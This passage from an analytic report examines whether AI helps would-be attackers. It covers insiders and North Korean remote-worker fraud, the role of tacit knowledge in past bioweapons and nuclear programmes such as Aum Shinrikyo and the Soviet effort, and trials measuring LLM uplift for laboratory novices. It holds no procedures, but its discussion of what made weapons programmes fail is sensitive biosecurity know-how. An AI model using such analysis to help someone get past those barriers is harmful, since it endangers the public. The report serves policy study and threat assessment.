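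Spying and computer sabotage are also much smaller steps than helping someone commit mass murder, so probably far fewer insiders would help with violence than would spy. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told union colleagues to "look out" if a holy war came. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had held extreme opinions while he had unescorted access to parts of the plants, but Bunn and Sagan describe no attack by him on any of them.

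If most insiders take the first step on their own or follow a friend, as these findings suggest, AI that improves outsiders' persuasion would mainly affect the minority whom a foreign service has to win over. AI has persuaded people better than expert persuaders in experiments, but the participants had agreed to a conversation about politics or charity. AI might also influence who volunteers, but nobody has measured that.

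### North Korean workers who get themselves hired

North Korea can obtain insiders without winning over a company's employees, by having its own people apply for jobs there. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes in which North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to do remote work for more than 70 American companies. Investigators say the scheme ran from 2019 to July 2025 and brought in about $3 million, according to InternetUA's *США викрили мережу фіктивних IT-працівників КНДР, які проникали в американські компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The total is much larger. Hyde (2026), in *FBI*, relays a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for what such workers earned North Korea in 2024.

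Some North Korean job applicants now use AI. Investigators from the security company Nisos got inside one North Korean cell and found that it relied on AI in job interviews (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*). Huntress, another security company, has seen North Korean applicants who use AI tools move beyond technology jobs into healthcare, sales and marketing (TechRadar, *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*).

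It is hard to say how much difference AI has made, because no public figures compare how often applicants get hired with and without it. The scheme that prosecutors described in October began in 2019, years before chatbots could help much with a job application, so this kind of fraud was possible without AI. AI may explain some of the spread into new occupations, but so may the fact that employers have become used to hiring people they never meet.

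The workers also still needed people in the United States. Employers sent laptops to American addresses, where helpers allegedly kept them running so that the workers appeared to be in the country. In September 2026 the FBI carried out operations at more than 40 suspected sites in Texas. Prosecutors have charged 14 people over the wider scheme. Ten of them are thought to be in China, and the two who have been arrested are US citizens accused of helping from inside the country. The charges are unproven, but if they are accurate, AI has made job interviews easier to pass, and the workers still need accomplices in places where US police can arrest them.

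A remote job can give a worker trusted access to a company's network, and with it the chance to steal data or extort the employer, but it does not put anyone inside a reactor building or an anthrax laboratory. AI's clearest effect on the supply of insiders is therefore in fully remote jobs. The main purpose of the North Korean schemes so far has been to earn wages.

### Approaches to existing employees

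There is very little public evidence that AI has helped anyone recruit an existing employee. The Justice Department has accused two Chinese nationals of trying to recruit US service members for China, but the methods the FBI's director described were traditional spycraft, and the FBI detected them. The National Academies committee warned in 2024 that American extremist groups were deliberately recruiting military personnel, which it considered a possible danger to nuclear sites, but it did not attribute this to AI. States have also recruited people for one-off sabotage in Europe, but attacking an unguarded target does not require an insider's access.

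In October 2026 federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's executives. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage.

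Nothing in the accusation suggests that AI made the engineer an insider. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the complaint alleges that he used his access to the building to enter a room he was not authorized to be in. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint cites searches in a workplace tool and technical questions to a chatbot from an account linked to a member of his family. Investigators have used people's AI queries as evidence against them in other cases too. An employee may leave more of these records than an outsider, because the employer can see what happens on its own systems.

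### Breaking in without an insider

An attacker who only wants information may not need an insider. Herbig wrote in 2017 that governments could now steal secrets directly across networks, "threatening to make spies obsolete". The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 shows how AI strengthens this possibility, since Anthropic's account of it mentions no employee who helped. A spy who will photograph documents for years takes a long time to recruit and may be caught at any meeting, whereas a hacking group can try many targets and steal from those it manages to breach.

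So far, remote intrusion has replaced insiders mainly for stealing information. The US has accused Russian officials of hacking into the computer system of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but the National Academies committee notes that no sabotage resulted. The intruders may not have wanted to cause any, so the case does not prove that they couldn't. Still, insiders can do things that no stolen password allows, such as carrying material out of a nuclear site or, like the bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi, standing armed beside the target.

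Better AI hacking could make insiders much less important for espionage while leaving them nearly as important for theft of dangerous materials and attacks on guarded people. It could even increase demand for insiders at some targets if defenders respond by disconnecting their most sensitive systems from outside networks, since people with physical access would then be more useful to attackers. No published figures show whether this has begun to happen.

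### Noticing insiders in time

Colleagues often see that something is wrong before an insider acts. In the study of computer sabotage, 97% of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried supervisors or co-workers, but their organisations ignored it. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he spent years defending suicide bombers to colleagues, yet every formal evaluation of his work was positive.

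Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody stopped him. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look discriminatory. Investigators had found his emails to a well-known terrorist, but two of their offices each thought the other was watching him. Detailed records of his behaviour stayed at his local base, and the official who reviewed the emails saw only the positive evaluations.

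An AI system that could read all of an organisation's records might have brought together Hasan's emails and his colleagues' complaints. But it would have found little from colleagues who kept quiet or wrote favourable reports to avoid trouble. Much of the failure came from people's incentives, and a better search tool would not have given anyone a reason to act.

The rarity of insiders creates another difficulty. Imagine an organisation with 100,000 employees, 10 of whom will betray it, and a monitoring system that flags 90% of the traitors and only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 traitors and about 1,000 innocent people:

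$$\frac{9}{9+1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people the system flags will be a real threat. The numbers are made up, and few systems would be this accurate, but any screening for something so rare has the same problem. AI could make the first check of each alarm take less work, but a human would still have to decide what to do about hundreds of people who had probably done nothing wrong.

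People also stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the US stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but nobody checked until they had been hammering on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of investigating them. A monitoring system that wrongly accuses many employees could also make some of them resentful enough to turn on their employer.

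Background checks have a different weakness, because they take place before many insiders intend any harm. The worker who stole uranium in 1992 had been at the plant for years. Others act only because someone threatens their families. Bunn and Sagan think employers can do a lot to reduce disgruntlement at little cost, by handling complaints fairly, recognising good work and dealing with managers who bully their staff. They add that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

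## How has missing hands-on skill stopped weapons programmes?

Bruce Ivins, whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had worked with anthrax for years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to hire Russian nuclear scientists, had nobody with comparable experience. In the early 1990s it spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. It released its biological products in and around Tokyo several times and, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one. But the cult also made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it, including on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

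According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without such an attack. Part of the reason is that few groups want mass death. That can't explain the failure of the Aum cult, which wanted mass death and had money, trained members and several years to work.

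### What people know but cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." It began partly as a political argument. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) explains that Polanyi feared government control of science. He argued that if much of what scientists know is too personal to write down, governments cannot take possession of it and should leave scientists alone.

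The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people leave it unspoken. *Weak* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't. A grandmother's recipe may not mention that she lets the dough rest, because she assumes everyone does. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. Most people can ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone could explain how they keep their balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge is what people absorb from living in a society, such as how to judge what drivers and pedestrians expect when cycling through city traffic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, uses a narrower idea, *communal* knowledge, which a team shares but no single member fully possesses. The staff of a busy restaurant can serve a hundred meals in an evening although none of them could describe the whole operation, and a rival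 who hired away one cook would not gain that ability.

One of Collins's cases involves more than one of these kinds. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how he greased a thread with oil from his own skin instead of the animal grease they had used. The trick can be described in one sentence, but too much or too little oil spoiled the result, and the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet figures.

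Publishing was not enough to pass on the skill either. Dennis describes how physicists at Berkeley wrote many papers about the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without a former student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure it would work.

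### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the organisation of weapons work

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, applied these ideas to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which she interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She thinks analysts went wrong by borrowing their methods from the nuclear field. A country cannot make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so it makes sense to judge a nuclear programme by its materials and equipment. Those for biological weapons have many civilian uses and are much easier to get. Officials therefore concluded that biological weapons were easy to make, when they should have looked for a different obstacle.

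In her account, that obstacle is a lack of experience. Living organisms behave less predictably than metals or chemicals, and scientists learn to handle them through long trial and error, usually alongside someone who already knows how. What they learn about one organism is of limited use with another, so a programme that switches organisms must almost start again.

If skill spreads mainly through personal contact, results depend on who works with whom and on what terms. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a debate between Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and four reviewers, sets out the internal and external factors she uses to explain a programme's progress. Internal factors include how the programme divides the work, how managers treat staff and whether specialists understand and trust each other. External factors include money, foreign help and how much the country's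 leaders care about the project.

Secrecy damages nearly all the internal factors. To keep a programme hidden, managers split it into compartments, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved it. Managers also choose staff for loyalty. Iraq's biological programme began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime replaced professional scientists with members of the ruling party. In South Africa, a dentist ran one facility because he was loyal to the head of the programme. Where failure brings punishment, people fake results. This resembles the security-control trade-off, but here leaders lose know-how as well as control.

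Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 more credit than it usually gets. She argues that it made weapons programmes worse at science by driving them underground. The treaty has no inspectors, and critics complain that driving programmes underground was all it did.

Experts can overlook how much they know. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters, whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said of course they could. She then asked him to describe the work from beginning to end, and at each stage he added something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had decided it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. Her questions may have nudged them towards her own view, but their first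 answers still left out most of what they had spent their careers learning.

### The Soviet and American programmes

The durations and costs in this table are the estimates in *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and cost | About 60 years, $35 billion | 27 years, $700 million | 6 years, $10 million |
| Organisation | Distant sites with little contact; political supervisors in each | No unified management; repeated reorganisation; low priority | Orders from one leader; work broken off and restarted |
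| Staff | Leading scientists, some trained by weapons specialists | Scientists from top universities, with no earlier programme to learn from | A few scientists and doctors, none with the right experience |
| Result | Working weapons, but not the new generation it wanted | Working weapons that disappointed the military | No known casualties |

The Soviet Union and the United States both had excellent scientists, but found that excellence in civilian research was not enough. When the Soviet Union set up a facility called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists, who still spent about five years learning weapons work from specialists at another Soviet facility. The Americans had started from nothing, and the veterans whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed thought they had needed about two decades to know enough. These figures are people's recollections of when they felt competent,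 so the difference is only a rough measure of how much time teachers saved.

Both programmes were badly managed, the Soviet one through too much political interference and the American one through too little political attention. Under Stalin, a campaign led by his favoured agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, removed many competent biologists from Soviet science, and later the KGB and the Communist Party kept representatives in every facility. Scientists lived with suspicion and the threat of dismissal or arrest, and some falsified results. In the United States, the armed services competed over the programme, officials kept reorganising it, and projects stopped and started. It also lacked a leader like General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and kept politicians informed and its funding secure.

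The Soviet programme had a twenty-year head start, but by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much as the American one. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty, and spent two more decades and enormous sums trying and failing to make weapons from genetically engineered organisms.

These were failures only by the standards of two superpowers. The Soviet Union made anthrax by the hundreds of tons. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if it was as badly organised as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that its size helped, because its scientists could escape Moscow's attention, whereas those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this explanation because Soviet scientists were far from autonomous.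 She partly credits a few facility directors and political figures who overcame the system's bad effects and put the country's existing know-how to use. She also doubts that scientists do good work whenever they are left alone. South Africa's programme had no political or military supervision, and its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

The cases are too few and too different for either side to show which factor mattered most. In the two large programmes, bad organisation wasted years and money but did not stop a rich and determined state from getting weapons.

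### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Much of what researchers know about Aum's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned these members closely about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had hurt people. The interviews took place long after the events, so some details remain uncertain.

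By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore goes too far in saying, in the Hear This Idea interview, that the people involved had no expertise in biology. But the programme's head did not have the right training. Bleek writes that he lacked tacit knowledge of the kind of organism he had chosen.

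Aum's way of working left little chance to acquire hands-on skill. The cult avoided ordinary scientific suppliers for fear of being traced. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while rank-and-file members helped to staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. Members who didn't know what they were making were unlikely to notice when it went wrong. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, changed priorities on a whim. His followers also looked for uranium in Australia and visited an archive in Serbia to study earthquake machines.

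The police once interrupted the programme unintentionally. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992, when it used a different organism. According to the 2016 roundtable, the group also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

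Aum moved on to larger quantities without checking whether its early work had succeeded. It kept going after attacks that had no effect, which Bleek sees as a reason to take failed attempts seriously, since a group that persists may eventually learn. The failures led Asahara to suspect instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

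The interviews led to a new explanation of one failure. Earlier writers had attributed it to a clerical error, a trial run or sabotage by a member. Danzig and colleagues suggest that the people involved knew the limits of what they had and were following a plan to overcome them, though the plan was almost certainly beyond their abilities. Bleek finds this plausible but speculative, and thinks the programme had so many weaknesses that fixing one would probably have made no difference.

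The cult's chemical programme killed people and its biological programme did not. The two shared a leader, a source of money and a need for secrecy, so none of these can fully explain the difference. Danzig's explanation is that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The training matters because chemistry requires tacit knowledge too, but an ordinary education in chemistry had apparently supplied enough of it. Even so, most of the cult's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemicals failed.

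This comparison also limits the organisational argument, because bad management did not prevent Aum from making sarin. Bad management seems to do the most damage when staff still have to learn the essential skills on the job.

Researchers disagree about how far Aum's failure applies to other groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that Aum's resources and peaceful surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are, so a group under attack or on the run should find the work even harder. Bleek is less reassured, because much of Aum's trouble came from its own bungling and the next group may be more competent.

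### Nuclear skills that can disappear

Weapons scientists can also lose tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would be, in a qualified sense, "uninvented". The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original learning.

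MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes mostly from attempts to copy the atomic bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but making the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, and it also took longer than the original project to build its own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, that some of the Soviet delay came from having to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, so the four years overstate how much missing skill slowed the work.

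An American case avoids this problem. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its staff had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, and worked in the same rich country. Dennis recounts that their first two tests failed badly, with one explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. They failed partly because the newcomers had insisted on trying new designs instead of repeating known work.

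Few people have ever had the full set of skills. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. When specialists retired after the Cold War, the United States had trouble reproducing a material it had previously made for its Trident warheads. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one factor that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

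States that buy equipment or plans still have to learn how to use them. Libya bought centrifuges on the black market but had nobody who could use them, so they were still in their crates when inspectors later found them. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enriched uranium from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up its programme.

In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information, and they did (Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). Their success seems to contradict the evidence above, but they only produced a design on paper, which is the part of the work that depends most on written knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly if they had the material. Dennis's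 conclusion seems about right that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop it. The delay gives governments time to notice the programme and act.

### Why manuals did not replace training

Far simpler attacks also take practice. The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months interviewing Islamist militants and police in Britain and Spain. He used the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge that fits in a manual, and *métis* for practical cunning that people get only by doing something and that varies from place to place. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded that the internet was good at spreading techne but not métis, and suggested that this was one reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of it for training.

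Kenney's cases are better evidence about manuals than the general rarity of bombings is, because the people in them had already decided to attack. In 2007 a group that included medical doctors failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. The four men who attacked London's transport system two years earlier had far less education, but two of them had trained in Pakistan. The four killed 52 people as well as themselves. Education was no substitute for practice in these plots, though one pair of plots proves little because luck matters so much in any single attack.

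Training in one setting did not always help in another. Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) describes two of the 9/11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom al-Qaeda had meant to be pilots. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but in California they struggled to rent a flat, learn English or manage flying lessons. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 had lived in Spain before the attack, and several had experience as drug traffickers.

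Practice also risks detection, because militants have to repeat a task to get better at it, and each time the police may notice. Some trainers have therefore cut back on practice, so their students leave with plenty of instruction but little skill, and then make mistakes that observant officers can spot. Skill is also lost when a suicide attacker succeeds, because he can't teach anyone what he learned.

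### How much can so few cases prove?

Of the five programmes studied in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, only the two superpowers' produced working weapons. Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only known attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread this type of weapon. If investigators were right about the letters, that attempt was the only one to succeed, and a trained insider carried it out. That fits the theory, but two cases are too few to calculate a success rate.

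Secrecy may also distort the sample. Researchers can study a programme once it has ended, its staff are willing to talk or the police have broken it up. A government with a successful secret programme would not let its scientists give interviews. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that American intelligence has a weak record of judging such programmes, so it could overestimate or underestimate them. This worry is smaller for terrorist groups, because a group that succeeded would presumably have used its weapon, and people would have noticed.

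The reviewers also disagreed with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about what counts as success. She defines it as producing a weapon that can cause mass casualties. But much of her evidence for Soviet and American failure is that the armed forces were dissatisfied, and armies want weapons that are predictable and safe for their own troops. Hymans notes that terrorists may have lower standards. He points to the 1979 accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accident is not a weapon. That is fair as a definition, but it does not address his worry that the barrier is lower for someone who doesn't care about precision.

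Some groups may never have tried to make biological weapons, and so never found out whether they had the skill. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, observes that terrorists weigh an uncertain project lasting years against conventional attacks they can carry out soon. Biological attacks are therefore absent partly because groups choose other methods, and perhaps because of how hard they believe the weapons are to make. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

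### Has technology already lowered the barrier?

The political scientists Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. They call the erosion partial and warn that analysts who ignore tacit knowledge will misjudge the threat. The erosion is probably greatest for weak tacit knowledge, which is unspoken only because nobody has asked about it, since online forums and video make it much easier to ask and to watch. Video can also demonstrate a bodily skill, but the viewer still has to practise it. The shared habits of an experienced team are even harder to pass on to a stranger.

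Machines can also take over work that once required hands-on skill. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now a laboratory buys a machine and trains people to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more sceptical. One of her former students found that the machine automates only one part of the process and that people still have to solve the problems it creates. The two accounts are compatible, because a user needs much less skill than before but still needs some. A beginner may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the machine or from their own mistake.

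Scientists and officials both have reasons to slant their claims about how much hands-on skill matters. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) criticises the common assumption that biology is becoming easy enough for outsiders to misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, by the same researchers, describes a dilemma for synthetic biologists, who want to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. If they are succeeding, their field is becoming more accessible to outsiders and so more dangerous, but if craft skill still matters, the field is safer and they have achieved less than they advertise.

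*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the sceptical case to AI, arguing that threat assessments overrate written knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining a programme's stages. The historical cases support that emphasis, but the scientists in them had neither modern laboratory equipment nor an AI assistant to answer questions at any hour. Researchers have since begun to measure the effect of such an assistant in controlled trials.

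## Does AI assistance make up for missing hands-on skill?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves practical biology. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the rest could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

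*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The result surprised many experts, and people on both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge have used it. But so few participants succeeded in either group that the result supports neither side as firmly as the headline figures suggest.

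### 153 beginners in a laboratory

None of the volunteers had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two groups and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate parts of a procedure that someone could misuse. Participants knew what they had to produce but not how, and had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could not ask other people for help, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the filters cannot explain why AI helped so little.

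The rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Core task with much careful, repeated handling | 69% | 55% |
| Core task that began with choices made at a computer | 16% | 18% |
| Final core task | 18% | 12% |
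| Additional measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares 4 people out of 77 with 5 out of 76. Dividing one success rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

One more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. The 95% interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

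In a statistical model combining all five tasks, AI raised success at a typical task of this kind by an estimated factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability that AI helped at least a little is 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. It is still fairly good evidence against a very large effect.

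AI did help people get started. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task with the most repeated handling, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success, though the trial cannot show how often.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 18% completed the core task that began at a computer and 12% completed the final one. If those successes had been unrelated, only about 2% of the group would have completed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. This is partly because people who dropped out failed every task. The rest is probably because some beginners are much better at this work than others, so the average beginner may be a poor guide to what the most able could do.

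Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped less, while people without it came to think it would have helped more. Heavy AI users were no more likely to succeed at the handling task, the only task with enough successes to analyse. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may teach manual skill better than reading about it, and that beginners often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

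Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median prediction was a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virology experts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting said 8% and 16%. These groups are small, but like the weapons veterans Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, the virologists seem to have overlooked how much they know.

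### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The models' test scores suggested that they could supply the biological knowledge, so the obvious explanation was that people had failed for lack of hands-on skill. To check this, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the findings.

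In the core task where the AI group had done slightly worse, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable approach before starting at the bench. They could do this entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 people seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

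Many of the 56, however, had requested several sets of materials that included the right one. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right materials but an unsuitable approach. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

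Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with a bad plan might have failed at the lab bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Wrong advice did not leave people much worse off than no advice, since 18% of the internet group completed the same task without AI. The reanalysis shows that AI failed to help with a problem that could be solved on paper, where it should have been most useful.

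A rough calculation shows how much better advice might have achieved. Suppose that all 60 people had started with a workable plan and that 41% of them had succeeded:

$$\frac{60 \times 12/29}{77} \approx 32\%$$

That is about 1.75 times the internet group's 18%. The calculation favors AI because it assumes everyone was as capable as the 29. Even so, two-thirds of the group would have failed this task, and most people failed the final one.

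According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but they base it on the newer models' answers rather than on observing beginners act on them.

### Two other laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Experts helped anyone who got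 stuck, which probably narrowed the difference, and the groups were so small that one person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

The study is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. They also doubt that studies like theirs can ever be large enough for ordinary significance tests, and would rather record in detail where people get stuck.

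The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is more positive about AI's usefulness in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* refers to internal studies in which beginners with an AI model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates and no results for people without AI. Active Site found no such link between use and success, and a link could arise even if AI didn't help, since persistent people both ask more questions and make more attempts.

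The institute found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with people using the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, a number invented for illustration, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The benefit for written plans is much clearer than any published for hands-on laboratory work.

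### Larger gains at the computer

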